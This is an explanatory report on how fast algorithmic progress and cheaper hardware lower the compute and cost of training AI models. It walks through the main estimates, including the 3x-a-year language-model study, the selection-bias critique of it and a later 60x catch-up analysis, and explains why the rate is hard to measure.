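# How fast algorithmic progress lowers the cost of training and fine-tuning AI models, and why the rate is hard to measure

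## What does "4.2 times cheaper each year" claim?

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is the fall over time in the computing needed to train a model to a fixed level of capability. It comes from better model designs, better training procedures and, as most estimates count it, better training data. Computing also gets cheaper, since newer chips do more arithmetic for the same money. Forecasts of training costs have to combine the two trends, and one recent forecast estimates that together they cut the cost of reaching a given capability 4.2-fold each year. At that rate, a job that costs $100 today would cost about $24 in a year and under $6 in two years. The 4.2 is the product of a 1.4-fold yearly improvement in hardware and a 3-fold yearly improvement in algorithms, and the rate for algorithms is much less certain.

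### Training and its price

A language model is a very long calculation that takes in text and predicts what comes next. The prediction depends on the model's weights, which CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes as the billions of numerical parameters that represent a model's knowledge. During training, a computer sets these weights by running text through the model, measuring the error in its prediction, and adjusting every weight slightly to reduce that error. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Researchers call this first and usually largest stage pre-training. Post-training covers everything after it, such as teaching the model to follow instructions.

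Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model to fit it to a task or subject. The developer or anyone else with the model's weights can do it. Some companies keep their weights on their own computers, while others publish open-weight models that anyone can download and train further.

Training compute is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A common rule of thumb estimates the total for a training run as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words). The six comes from the operations each weight takes part in for each token, which are one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, and about four more while the training procedure works out the correction. A model with 10 billion weights that trains on a trillion tokens therefore uses about 6 × 10²² FLOP. Fine-tuning the same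 model on 100 million tokens uses about 6 × 10¹⁸, one ten-thousandth as much.

To turn FLOP into money, divide by what a dollar buys:

dollar cost = FLOP needed for the capability ÷ FLOP per dollar

Suppose a dollar buys 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the pre-training run above costs $60,000. If the 4.2 figure holds, a year later better methods reach the same capability with 2 × 10²² FLOP and a dollar buys 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the run costs about $14,300. The FLOP needed have fallen to a third and the FLOP per dollar have grown by a factor of 1.4, so the cost has fallen by a factor of 3 × 1.4 = 4.2. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) calls the combination of hardware price-performance (FLOP per dollar) and algorithmic efficiency "compute investment efficiency".

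On a logarithmic scale, where multiplication becomes addition, the algorithmic factor of 3 accounts for about 77 per cent of the yearly fall in cost and the hardware factor of 1.4 for the rest. Lowering the algorithmic rate from 3 to 2 would reduce the product from 4.2 to 2.8, while lowering the hardware rate from 1.4 to 1.3 would reduce it only to 3.9.

Multiplying the rates also assumes that no improvement is counted in both, which may not hold. Recent chips do far more operations per second on low-precision numbers than on high-precision ones, but a developer can only use the faster mode with training methods that tolerate the imprecision. A forecaster could reasonably count that gain as hardware progress or as algorithmic progress, but counting it as both would overstate the fall in cost.

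The numerator of the fraction refers to a capability, not a particular model. Someone who repeats an old training run exactly, with the same design and data, needs as many FLOP as before and saves only through cheaper computing and better use of the chips. To gain the factor of 3, they would have to reach the same performance with newer methods. The identity also covers only computing, so it leaves out salaries, failed experiments and data purchases, and neither rate implies that these get cheaper.

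### Where the figure comes from

The 4.2 figure comes from a 2026 essay about how long the safeguards built into open-weight models stay expensive to undo. Its author multiplied two published rates and used the result to project training costs over the following years.

The essay gives two projections. One uses 1.4 alone, as a floor, which assumes that algorithms contribute nothing. The other uses 4.2, which the author describes as a naive extrapolation of a central estimate. The author considers algorithmic progress hard to quantify and says it comes more in jumps than along a smooth trend. The author also left out the possibility of another large jump, to avoid tilting the results towards pessimism, so 4.2 was not meant as an upper limit. Over three years, costs fall about 2.7-fold under the floor and about 74-fold under the extrapolation. This 27-fold difference comes entirely from the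 algorithmic rate of 3 per year, compounded over three years (3 × 3 × 3).

Even the floor holds only if FLOP per dollar keeps improving as it has and the person paying for the run can buy compute at those prices.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) do the same arithmetic with slightly different inputs in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which considers how much computing inspectors would have to monitor under a treaty that limits large training runs. They estimate that hardware improves by a factor of about 1.3 a year and algorithms by about 3, which multiply to 3.9. To illustrate the algorithmic rate, they imagine a model that takes 10,000 H100s (a data-centre chip made by Nvidia) to train in 2022 and only about 1,000 in 2024. Two years at 3 is a factor of 9, so the exact figure would be 1,111 chips. The example uses the algorithmic rate alone and involves no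 prices. Scher and Thiergart conclude from it and the hardware trend that a monitoring scheme aimed at a fixed capability must either cover a wide range of computing from the start or keep expanding its coverage.

### A curve that moves left

Epoch AI, the research organisation that is the essay's source for both rates, explains algorithmic progress with a simple graph. The horizontal axis shows training compute, the total FLOP used to train a model, and the vertical axis shows capability. With any given method, more compute gives more capability, so the line rises from left to right. When someone finds a better method, such as a way to filter poor text out of the training data or a new way to encode each word's position in a passage, every level of capability takes less compute and the whole line moves to the left.

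The size of that move is the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which the old method's compute would have to increase to match the new method's results. If the old method needs 3 × 10²² FLOP to reach some test score and the new one needs 10²², the gain is 3. The gain measures compute, not how much better the model performs. Where the line is nearly flat, tripling the compute may hardly change the score.

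A developer can use an efficiency gain to reach the same capability with less compute or to train a better model with the same compute. Epoch AI describes the second option in terms of "effective compute", which is actual compute multiplied by the gain. With a gain of 3, a training run of 10²² FLOP performs as well as a run of 3 × 10²² FLOP would have under the old method. Successive gains also multiply, so innovations worth 1.5 and 2 give a combined gain of 3 if their effects don't overlap.

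A yearly rate is easiest to interpret when the new line is parallel to the old one, because the gain is then the same at every level of compute. Epoch AI acknowledges that assuming parallel lines is a simplification. If the new line is steeper, the gain grows with the size of the training run, and a yearly rate means little without the scale at which it holds.

Some researchers report a yearly factor and others a halving time, the number of months it takes for the compute needed to fall by half. A year contains 12/T halving periods, so a halving time of T months is a factor of 2^(12/T) a year. For example, a halving time of 8 months is a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.83, a year. The table shows the other rates converted with the same formula.

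| Yearly factor | Halving time | Total fall after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 31.7 months | 2.2-fold |
| 1.4 | 24.7 months | 2.7-fold |
| 2.83 | 8.0 months | 23-fold |
| 3 | 7.6 months | 27-fold |
| 3.7 (2.83 × 1.3) | 6.4 months | 50-fold |
| 4.2 (3 × 1.4) | 5.8 months | 74-fold |

If an 8-month halving time is not rounded up to a factor of 3 a year, and the hardware rate is 1.3, as Scher and Thiergart have it, rather than 1.4, the product is 3.7 instead of 4.2. Each input has changed by less than a tenth, which is well within any reasonable margin of error, but the difference compounds. Compared with 3.7, a rate of 4.2 implies a cost about a third lower after three years and about half as large after five. This is a good reason to distrust the decimal place. "Roughly fourfold" would be a fairer statement of what the two inputs support, even if both are right.

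### Catching up and moving ahead

The line's shift to the left can be measured in two ways. Catch-up progress is how fast the required compute falls for a capability that some model has already reached. Frontier progress is how much improved methods raise the best capability attainable with a given amount of compute. On the graph, catch-up progress is the horizontal distance the line moves at a capability already reached, and frontier progress is the vertical distance it moves at the far right, where the compute budgets are largest.

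A cost forecast of the 4.2 kind needs catch-up progress. It fixes a capability that exists today and follows the price of reproducing it.

If the lines were parallel and every developer had the same methods, the distinction would hardly matter, because a single shift would determine both distances. In practice, the second developer to reach a given level has advantages that the first one lacked. It knows that the target is reachable and, more usefully, it can train a model on the outputs of the stronger one, a technique called distillation that can save a great deal of compute. So the compute needed to match last year's best model may fall very quickly while the best attainable model improves at a more ordinary pace, which makes one rate a poor estimate of the other. The bias could also run the opposite way, because a method that helps only in very large training runs improves the best attainable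 model but does little for somebody reproducing an older, smaller model with modest compute.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* makes a related distinction between an "access effect", where greater efficiency lets more people and organisations afford to train a model of a given capability, and a "performance effect", where those who could already afford it get a better model for the same money. Scher and Thiergart use the performance effect to argue that whoever has the most compute may well keep the most capable systems, so a policy concerned only with the highest capability at any moment could focus on a few large developers. Such a policy does not address concerns about a fixed capability, because a small group can eventually afford what the leaders had years before, even though the leaders may by then be further ahead than ever. The 4.2 figure came from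 a question about safeguards that concerns a fixed capability, so the access effect, and with it the catch-up rate, is the relevant one.

### Where the figure can fail

The algorithmic factor of 3 may be wrong. An Epoch AI newsletter piece, which gives its author's views and not the organisation's, sets out the published estimates for pre-training, whose error bars together run from about 1.1 to 300 a year. The piece advises against confidently declaring that the rate is 3, or any other particular number. Its best guess, which also covers post-training, is around 10, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50, so 3 is near the lower end. With hardware kept at 1.4, these figures imply that costs fall 14-fold a year, with a range from 2.8 to 70. The piece acknowledges that the interval is one informed person's judgement.

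The 3 may also be a fair estimate of something other than what the forecast needs. Researchers usually measure capability by how well a model predicts text or scores on standard tests, and developers can tune a model to do well on tests without making it equally better at other work. The term "algorithmic progress" is also a little misleading, because Epoch AI suggests that much of what it covers may come from better training data. This matters for the forecast because a published algorithm is free to copy, but a carefully built dataset may not be. A developer who has the method but lacks the data will not get the full reduction in compute, and paying for the data would offset part of the saving with an expense that the cost identity leaves out.

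The rate may also be right for the models it was estimated from but not apply to the model or budget in question. The essay's example is a scientific model that learned from something other than ordinary text, while the estimate of 3 comes from language models. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* lists the unequal distribution of efficiency improvements among the factors that shape who ends up with which capabilities, and a leading company's unpublished techniques don't lower an outsider's costs. If the gains grow with the size of the run, a rate measured on the largest models would also overstate the savings for someone with a few thousand dollars. Fine-tuning is an even harder case, because a person who fine-tunes an open-weight model has to keep its design and number of weights, so an improvement that works by replacing the design cannot make that job cheaper.

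## How was the estimate of 3x a year for algorithmic progress made?

The estimate of 3x a year comes from a statistical analysis of language models that others had already trained and published. The method was developed from two studies of image recognition, a field with a standard test and several years of comparable results.

### Image recognition

In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet set a new standard for recognising the contents of photographs. Hernandez and Brown (2020), two OpenAI researchers, calculated how much less compute later networks needed to match it in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. Their target was AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. To reach it, a network had to include the correct label among its five best guesses for 79.1 per cent of the photographs. They trained a series of later networks, mostly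 from public code, and counted the compute each had used by the time it reached the target. They did this by multiplying the FLOP per photograph by the number of photographs in the training set and the number of passes through the set.

EfficientNet, the most efficient network of 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. It made 22 times fewer passes and used half as many FLOP in each. Over those seven years, the compute needed halved about every 16 months, or fell by a factor of 1.7 a year. Moore's law, a rule of thumb for how fast chips improve, would have given a factor of 11 over the same period.

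This method has the strength that somebody has actually trained the new network to the old standard, but the result still depends on details of the comparison. AlexNet reached 78.8 per cent after 62 passes and took another 28 to gain the last 0.3 points. If its developers had stopped at 62, the measured gain would have been a factor of 30 instead of 44. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that controls how large a correction each training step makes, which often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4.

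The choice of target matters even more. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, point out that an old design can reach an easy target with only a little more compute than a new one, which makes progress look slow, but might need an enormous amount to reach a hard target, which makes progress look extremely fast. They calculate that the rate from Hernandez and Brown's method could vary about tenfold depending on the target.

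They instead took each network at its published accuracy and fit one formula to the whole set, with accuracy depending on compute, data and year of publication. They used the formula to calculate how much extra compute would have improved accuracy as much as one more year of research did. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a 95 per cent interval from 4 to 25 months. This is equivalent to a factor of 2.5 a year, with a range from 1.4 to 8. This approach doesn't require choosing a target accuracy, but the estimate could be wrong if the formula has the wrong form.

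### The language models in the study

Erdil and Besiroglu then joined a larger group that applied the same approach to text in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The group collected data on more than 400 language models from about 200 papers and did its own tests on 25 of them. The analysis required each model's error on a standard test, publication date, number of weights and amount of training data, which the group had for 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. The largest of these 231 models took over 100 million times as much compute as the smallest.

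The tests were two versions of WikiText, which consists of Wikipedia articles, and Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. Researchers have used them for many years, so old and new models have scores on the same material. A model reads the text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its error, called the loss, is the average negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that did come next. A model that gives the right token a probability of 1 in 20 every time has a loss of ln 20, or about 3.0. Papers usually report perplexity instead, which is 20 in this example.

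Some papers present a dozen or more nearly identical variants of one model, which would have counted as independent evidence. For the main analysis, Ho and colleagues therefore kept at most three models from any paper, which removed roughly another 50 models.

### Adding time to a scaling law

The analysis starts from a scaling law, a fitted formula for how a model's error depends on its size and training data. Hoffmann and colleagues had published this one in 2022:

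L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the error that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra error from having a finite model, and the third is the extra error from finite data. A and B set the size of these terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. If β is 0.04, for example, ten times as much data reduces the third term by about 9 per cent.

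The formula describes one method at one time. To bring in progress, Ho and colleagues treat better methods as if they multiplied the weights and the data. A model from a later year performs like an older one with more of both, and the multiplier grows exponentially with time. Substituting this into the scaling law gives

L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−a·t) + (B/D^β) × e^(−b·t)

where t is the number of years since some reference date. The new constants a and b are the yearly rates at which the two error terms shrink when N and D stay the same. A computer searches for the values of all these constants that best reproduce the observed losses.

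The formula could take many forms. Progress might affect only the use of data or only the use of weights. The constants might differ between the tests, and the exponents might differ between older designs and the transformer, the design introduced in 2017 that underlies most current language models. Ho and colleagues wrote down 15 such variants and combined each with six strengths of a penalty that discourages large constants, which gave about 90 candidates. They compared the candidates by cross-validation. For each candidate, they left out one language model, fitted the formula to the rest, predicted the loss of the missing one, and repeated this for every model in the set.

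They chose a variant with separate values of A and B for each test but common exponents and common rates of progress. Its predictions account for about 91 per cent of the variation in the losses of the left-out models. Another variant predicted slightly better, but it had two more constants and gave a different rate of progress for each test. They also omitted E, because they could not estimate it precisely from their data. When they added it back as a check, the halving time hardly changed.

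A formula can predict losses well in cross-validation and still misjudge how much of the improvement came from scale and how much from methods. Variants in which the exponents differ between designs or change over the years scored almost as well as the preferred one, accounting for 88 to 91 per cent of the variation. If the exponents change, no single yearly factor applies at every scale. The preferred variant has the advantage of giving one rate, but there is little evidence for choosing it over the others.

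### From the formula to a rate

The first public version of the study gives α = 0.068, a = 0.004, β = 0.040 and b = 0.036. One year of progress multiplies the data term by e^(−0.036), a fall of about 3.5 per cent. To get the same fall from more data alone, a developer would have to multiply the data by a factor f for which f^(−0.040) = e^(−0.036), so f = e^(0.036/0.040) = e^0.9, or about 2.46. The same calculation for the weights gives e^(0.004/0.068), or about 1.06.

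Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two factors multiply. One year of progress is equivalent to having 2.46 × 1.06, or about 2.6, times the compute, which means the compute needed halves every 8.7 months. Ho and colleagues repeated the fit on 100 random resamplings of their data and report the median halving time, 8.4 months. They round this to 8 months in the abstract, which gives a factor of 2.8 a year, and other people round that to 3.

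The step from 3.5 per cent to a factor of 2.46 is the most sensitive part of the calculation. Error falls so slowly with more data that even a small yearly improvement has the same effect as a large increase in data, and the size of that increase depends heavily on β. Raising β from 0.04 to 0.05 would lower the factor from 2.46 to 2.05, and the study's 95 per cent interval for β runs from 0.023 to 0.062.

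The fit does not support concluding from the example that nearly all progress consists of using data better, because neither a nor b is statistically distinguishable from zero on its own. Across the resamplings, the estimates of a and b move in opposite directions, and only their combined effect is reasonably stable.

The study's most quoted number, a gain of about 22,000 times, comes from extending the rate over the whole period from 2014 to 2023. Those nine years contain 14.4 halving periods of 7.5 months, and 2^14.4 is about 22,000. At that rate, a developer in 2014 would have needed about 22,000 times as much compute as a developer in 2023 to reach the same performance. Ho and colleagues call this a naive extrapolation and say that they see no gain of even 10,000 times in their data. Controlled experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggest that most of the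 gain comes from a few changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run.

The yearly factor of 3 is also an average over a decade of uneven progress, with at least one large jump. By the study's estimate, the transformer alone gave the same gain as using about 10 times more compute (90 per cent interval 4 to 35), or nearly two years of average progress.

### How wide is the interval?

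The March 2024 preprint gives a 95 per cent interval of about 5 to 14 months, or 1.8x to 5.3x a year. The abstract of the version that appeared later that year at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, gives a 90 per cent interval of around 2 to 22 months, or 1.5x to 64x a year. Most of the difference comes from reporting a different interval rather than from greater uncertainty.

In both versions of the paper, Ho and colleagues calculated two intervals. One is for their preferred variant of the formula and accounts only for noise in the data. The other combines several variants, so it also accounts for uncertainty about which formula is right. The preprint's abstract reports the first interval and the conference abstract reports the second, so the table compares intervals of the same kind, in months.

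| Estimate | Median | 90% interval | 95% interval | Median as a yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, preferred variant | 8.4 | not given | 4.5 to 14.3 | 2.7 |
| Preprint, ten best candidates | 7.8 | not given | 1.5 to 17.6 | 2.9 |
| Conference version, preferred variant | 6.1 | 3.3 to 11.3 | 2.4 to 14.8 | 3.9 |
| Conference version, combined variants | 7.5 | 1.7 to 22.5 | 0.9 to 24.6 | 3.0 |

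Some of the widening was real. Ho and colleagues give two reasons for the changes. They rechecked the data and corrected errors, which moved the results by less than the uncertainty they had already reported. They also changed how they combined the variants. The preprint used the ten best candidates, several of which could be the same variant with a different penalty. The later version used each variant once, which better represents the disagreement between variants.

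The range of 2 to 22 months is probably a 90 per cent interval, though sources differ. The conference abstract and an appendix call it 90 per cent, while the main text labels the same figures, 1.7 to 22.5, as 95 per cent. The main text's label looks like a mistake, because a note in the appendix gives a wider range, 0.9 to 24.6, alongside the preprint's 95 per cent figures. Epoch AI lists the study as "3× per year (95% CI: 1.5× to 64×)", but those bounds are halving times of 22 and 2 months converted to yearly rates, so this too should be a 90 per cent interval.

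Parker Whitfill, a critic of the study, later found an error in its code, but Epoch AI says correcting it did not change the numbers much. The wider interval comes from the revised data and method, and the central estimate is still about 3x a year.

The fast end of the interval is less believable than the slow end. A halving time of 22.5 months would mean a 28-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, which is low but possible. A halving time of 1.7 months would mean a roughly 10¹⁹-fold gain, which is unlike anything in the history of the field. Ho and colleagues are themselves sceptical of the very fast end and say they include it for transparency.

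Even this interval does not cover every reasonable choice. The study defines D as the size of the training set, however many times the model goes through it. If D is the total number of tokens the model processes, the median halving time drops from 6.1 months (a factor of 3.9 a year) to 3.0 months (16 a year), or to 1.7 months (over 100 a year) if models with no reported number of passes are counted as having made one. Ho and colleagues have good reason to distrust the faster figures, because some papers report 100 to 1,000 passes through the same text, and the later passes teach a model very little. An intermediate definition, with diminishing returns for repeated text, gives a halving time of 3.4 or 5.8 months. But in the rule that compute is 6 × N × D, D includes every token processed, repeats and all, so the study's "effective compute" only approximates the FLOP that a developer pays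 for.

Ho and colleagues also ran a simpler check that doesn't use the formula. They picked out models that matched the loss of an earlier one and plotted how their training compute fell over time. For two reference models, Megatron-LM and ALiBi, compute halved every 11.7 and 16.6 months respectively, which means it fell by factors of 2.0 and 1.7 a year. The preprint used a partly different set of reference models and found halving times of 14.9, 5.9 and 6.9 months. Each trend is based on a handful of models, so this is weak evidence, but it makes a rate of 2 as easy to defend as a rate of 4.

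### Whitfill's objection

All these calculations assume that every developer who publishes in a given year has equally good methods, because the quality of methods in the formula depends only on the date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this assumption is hard to believe and can distort the result. The note is about Ho and colleagues' 2024 study, but Whitfill thinks the problem affects almost every estimate based on published models instead of experiments.

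Suppose two developers release models in the same year, and the one with ten times as much data also has better methods. Its model makes smaller errors for both reasons, but the formula has no term for differences in method within a year, so the fit attributes the whole advantage to data and overstates how much data helps. The study measures a year of progress by the amount of data or weights that would have had the same effect, so it then understates progress. If the developers with more data have worse methods, the study overstates progress.

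Whitfill argues that the published rate could be too low or too high. Firms with the largest datasets tend to have strong engineering teams, which would make the rate too low. But a firm with better methods can lead the market with a modest amount of data, so it has less reason to collect more, which would make the rate too high.

To see how large the bias could be, Whitfill ran simulations using the study's real dataset sizes and dates, with made-up differences in quality between developers. The true rate of progress in the simulations was 45 per cent a year. The fitted rate was 16.5 per cent when the correlation between data and hidden quality was 0.5, and 93 per cent when it was −0.5. Whitfill had to assume how much developers differ, which affects the results, and warns against taking the exact sizes of the bias too seriously.

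Whitfill also offers evidence that the estimate may be too high. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated β from experiments that kept the method fixed, so differences between developers could not affect the result. A later reanalysis puts their value at about 0.37, compared with about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. The rate of progress is b divided by β, so if 0.37 is right and b stays the same, the study overstates the rate about ninefold. Because the rate is an exponent, correcting it would reduce the yearly factor from 3 to about 1.13, a halving time of nearly six years, and algorithms would be improving more slowly than hardware.

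There are good reasons not to accept that figure. Whitfill calls it a first-pass estimate, and *Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill's short summary of the note, describes the evidence for it as weak. The two exponents also measure different things. Hoffmann and colleagues' β describes how fast the reducible part of the error falls, because their formula includes E, while Ho and colleagues left E out, so their β describes how fast the total error falls, which is bound to be slower. Leaving out E should lower b in about the same proportion as β, and the ratio between them would then change little, so replacing β alone exaggerates the problem.

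In their preprint, Ho and colleagues had noted the gap between the exponents but explained it differently. About 80 per cent of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. The competing scaling laws have similar slopes over much of that range, so the data cannot distinguish a large exponent from a small one. In their fit, total error falls roughly as the 1/20 power of compute, close to the exponent of 0.048 that Kaplan and colleagues found in experiments in 2020 with a formula that also has no E. Ho and colleagues considered whether the missing E explained the gap, but gave this explanation little weight because adding the term barely changed the exponents. However, the fitted E was near zero for the main test, so this check was weak evidence against the explanation.

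Whitfill's own algebra gives another reason for doubt. In the simplified case where only data limits performance, the fitted β equals the true β times (1 + s), where s is the slope of log hidden quality against log data among models of the same date. For selection alone to reduce a true β of 0.37 to a fitted β of 0.04, s would have to be about −0.89. A developer with ten times as much data would then typically use it nearly eight times less efficiently. Some large developers may be wasteful, but it is hard to believe that their methods are poor enough to cancel nearly all the benefit of their extra data.

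Anson Ho, the study's first author, replied in the newsletter piece for Epoch AI, conceding that the assumption of equal methods is clearly false and calling the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". But Ho still thinks that compute requirements fall several-fold a year, partly because different approaches all produce fast rates and this is unlikely to be a coincidence. That argument is weaker if, as Whitfill says, nearly all those approaches have the same flaw. The objection makes the rate more uncertain in both directions, but it doesn't convincingly show that the true figure is much lower than 3. Whitfill suggests running experiments in which the researcher decides how much compute each method gets.

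### What the study leaves out

The estimate of 3x a year covers only pre-training. Ho and colleagues exclude anything that improves a model afterwards, such as better fine-tuning techniques or prompts that make a model write out its reasoning before answering. They note that such methods can greatly improve performance in programming and mathematics. Post-training has become much more important since 2023, and Epoch AI says that developers publish too little about the compute they use for it to estimate a reliable trend. The data behind the 3x estimate also stop in 2023, and *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds much faster rates among later models.

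Loss on Wikipedia text is also a narrow measure of capability. It covers a lot of general knowledge and grammar, but people train models to do other tasks. A small fall in loss may come with a large improvement at one of those tasks, or with none.

The loss can also fall for reasons that have little to do with general ability. Ho and colleagues cite a model of 1.3 billion weights whose perplexity on WikiText fell by about a third, from 8.27 to 5.59, when its developers added Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data without making the dataset larger. In the study, a year of algorithmic progress corresponds to a fall of about 10 per cent, so this one change would look like more than three years of progress. The effect probably doesn't explain the whole trend, because few models in the study had no exposure to the relevant text, and a fit restricted to the largest group with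 similar exposure gave a halving time of 5.7 months, close to the main result. Newer models also take in longer passages before each prediction. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that the yearly fall in loss from this alone could be 10 to 60 per cent as large as the fall from algorithmic progress.

Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models because they expected distillation to change the relation between size, data and error. The exclusion is sensible for measuring how methods improve, but it matters particularly for forecasting costs. The compute a developer needs to catch up may fall faster than 3-fold a year if the developer can use distillation, even if the study's estimate is exactly right.

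## Why do later estimates run from 3x to 60x a year?

Estimates made since the 2024 study of language models use newer models and include some of the gains from post-training. Their central values range from about 3x to about 60x a year, partly because they cover different periods, but mostly because researchers tracked different things: the cheapest model to reach an old standard, the best model available at the time, or the price of using an existing model.

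### A line through the cheapest models

The most direct way to measure catch-up progress needs no scaling law. It starts with a list, in order of release, of the models that have reached a chosen level of capability, and keeps only those that took less training compute than every earlier model on the list. A straight line is then fitted to the logarithm of these models' compute against their release dates, and its slope is the rate at which the compute needed for that capability has fallen.

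Aaron Scher did this in December 2025, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, for models from March 2023 to September 2025. Scher used compute estimates from Epoch AI's database, with some corrections, and measured capability with the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The index was then an average of ten standard tests. Scher set thresholds five points apart and, for the main result, used only models whose compute estimates Epoch AI rates as "confident" or "likely".

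| Score to reach | Models on the line | Period | Yearly fall in compute | Range when any one model is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | Mar 2023 to Aug 2025 | 16-fold | 9 to 22 |
| 10 | 3 | Mar 2023 to Apr 2024 | 70-fold | 1.2 to 10 million |
| 15 | 6 | Mar 2023 to Jul 2025 | 11-fold | 8 to 13 |
| 20 | 8 | Mar 2023 to Jul 2025 | 9-fold | 8 to 33 |
| 25 | 7 | Jul 2024 to Jul 2025 | 210-fold | 50 to 320 |
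| 30 | 5 | Dec 2024 to Sep 2025 | 17-fold | 14 to 26 |
| 35 | 5 | Jan to Sep 2025 | 26-fold | 21 to 9,500 |
| 40 | 6 | Jan to Sep 2025 | 16-fold | 9 to 17,000 |
| 45 | 6 | Feb to Sep 2025 | 30,000-fold | 3,300 to 210,000 |
| 50 | 2 | Aug to Sep 2025 | 2-fold | |
| 55 | 2 | Aug to Sep 2025 | 11-fold | |
| 60 | 2 | Aug to Sep 2025 | 6-fold | |

The median of these twelve rates is 16-fold a year, so the compute needed halves about every three months. Scher also averaged the slopes with subjective weights, giving no weight to the three highest levels, where each line joins just two models released a few weeks apart. The weighted average is 57-fold a year, which the title rounds to 60.

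Two score levels, 45 and 25, account for almost all of the difference between 16 and 57. Without the line for a score of 45, the weighted average would be 25-fold, and without the line for a score of 25 as well, it would be 17-fold. The line for 45 starts with xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025 and covers less than seven months. It falls about 330-fold in that time, a rate equal to 30,000-fold over a full year. About a week after Grok 3, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with roughly a tenth of the compute, according to the estimates. The line therefore starts from a model that used far more compute than it needed, and Scher acknowledges that algorithms did not improve tenfold in a week.

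Scher checked the trend on two open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months later, took 11 times less compute and scored higher, which is equivalent to a reduction in training compute of about 47-fold a year. However, the newer model writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. It produced about 60 million tokens on the index's tests, compared with 8.5 million for the older model. At Scher's preferred prices, running the tests cost about $38 instead of $3.40, or about 11 times as much. Reasoning can't account for the whole saving in training compute, because the two models were also close in ability before post-training.

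### What survives the objections

Most lines in the table are fitted to only five to eight models, so one unusual model can change the slope a lot. Scher tested this by leaving out each model in turn, reselecting the cheapest of the rest, and refitting the line. The line for a score of 10, which has only three models, then shows anything from almost no progress to a ten-million-fold fall each year. But at eight of the nine levels with any weight in the average, the slowest result is still about 8-fold a year, so no single model explains why these rates are so much higher than 3-fold.

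A commenter suspected that two models, Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, were driving the result, because their developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with a great deal of compute. When Scher repeated the analysis without them, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the commenter accepted that they were not. The commenter was still right that catching up with a wasteful model is easier than catching up with an efficient one, so a single rate may describe neither case well. Missing data make this worse. For example, the database has no good compute estimate for OpenAI's o1, which reached Grok 3's level earlier and may have used less compute. If it did, a line starting with o1 would be less steep.

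Errors in the compute estimates are another problem, because the method always selects the model with the lowest estimate. An early version of the analysis gave rates such as 200-fold a year, until Scher found that the database greatly understated the compute used by a couple of models. The result still depends on which estimates are included. With only the "confident" estimates, the median is 13-fold a year and the weighted average 47-fold. With every available estimate, including the poor ones, the median is 70-fold, and the line for a score of 50 implies an absurd fall of more than 10¹⁶-fold a year.

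Leaving out one model at a time cannot reveal a bias that all the newer models share. Developers tune newer models more closely to these tests, and test questions leak into training data over time; both raise scores. The index also included many tasks in which a model uses tools over several steps. Very few developers trained models for this in 2023, so the older models may score lower than their other abilities would suggest.

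Scher counts the move to reasoning models as algorithmic progress, like the switch to the transformer, and argues that running costs are usually small. The commenter replied that running costs do matter for the hardest tasks that are currently worth paying for a model to do. Scher's approach is reasonable for a forecast of training costs alone, but it overstates the saving for someone who must also run the model.

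Scher and the commenter were closer on the rate itself. The commenter thought that 3x a year was too low for catch-up progress, and that 16x to 26x was reasonable, or slightly high, for the cost of reaching a given test score. Taking other evidence into account, Scher estimates 20x a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2x to 200x.

### A forecast that nobody can score

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an open-weight model released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the index after training with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 the least training compute needed to score 65 would be about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, with an 80 per cent interval from 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴. The commenter predicted about 3 × 10²³, a 13-fold fall, with an interval from 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴. A fall of only threefold would put the figure at about 1.3 × 10²⁴, inside Scher's interval but just above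 the commenter's.

Artificial Analysis changed the index before the year was over. Version 4.0 used harder tests, and VentureBeat reported that the top models scored 50 or below, compared with 73 on the previous version. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several tests and gave more weight to tasks in which models act over many steps. When it made a smaller update on 6 August, the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 63, and no model had reached 65 on that scale with any amount of compute. On 4 September it dropped a science test that the best models had mastered and added two new tests. The index had reached version 5.0 by 1 November, according to Raschka's gallery of language models, which records the scores from each version separately.

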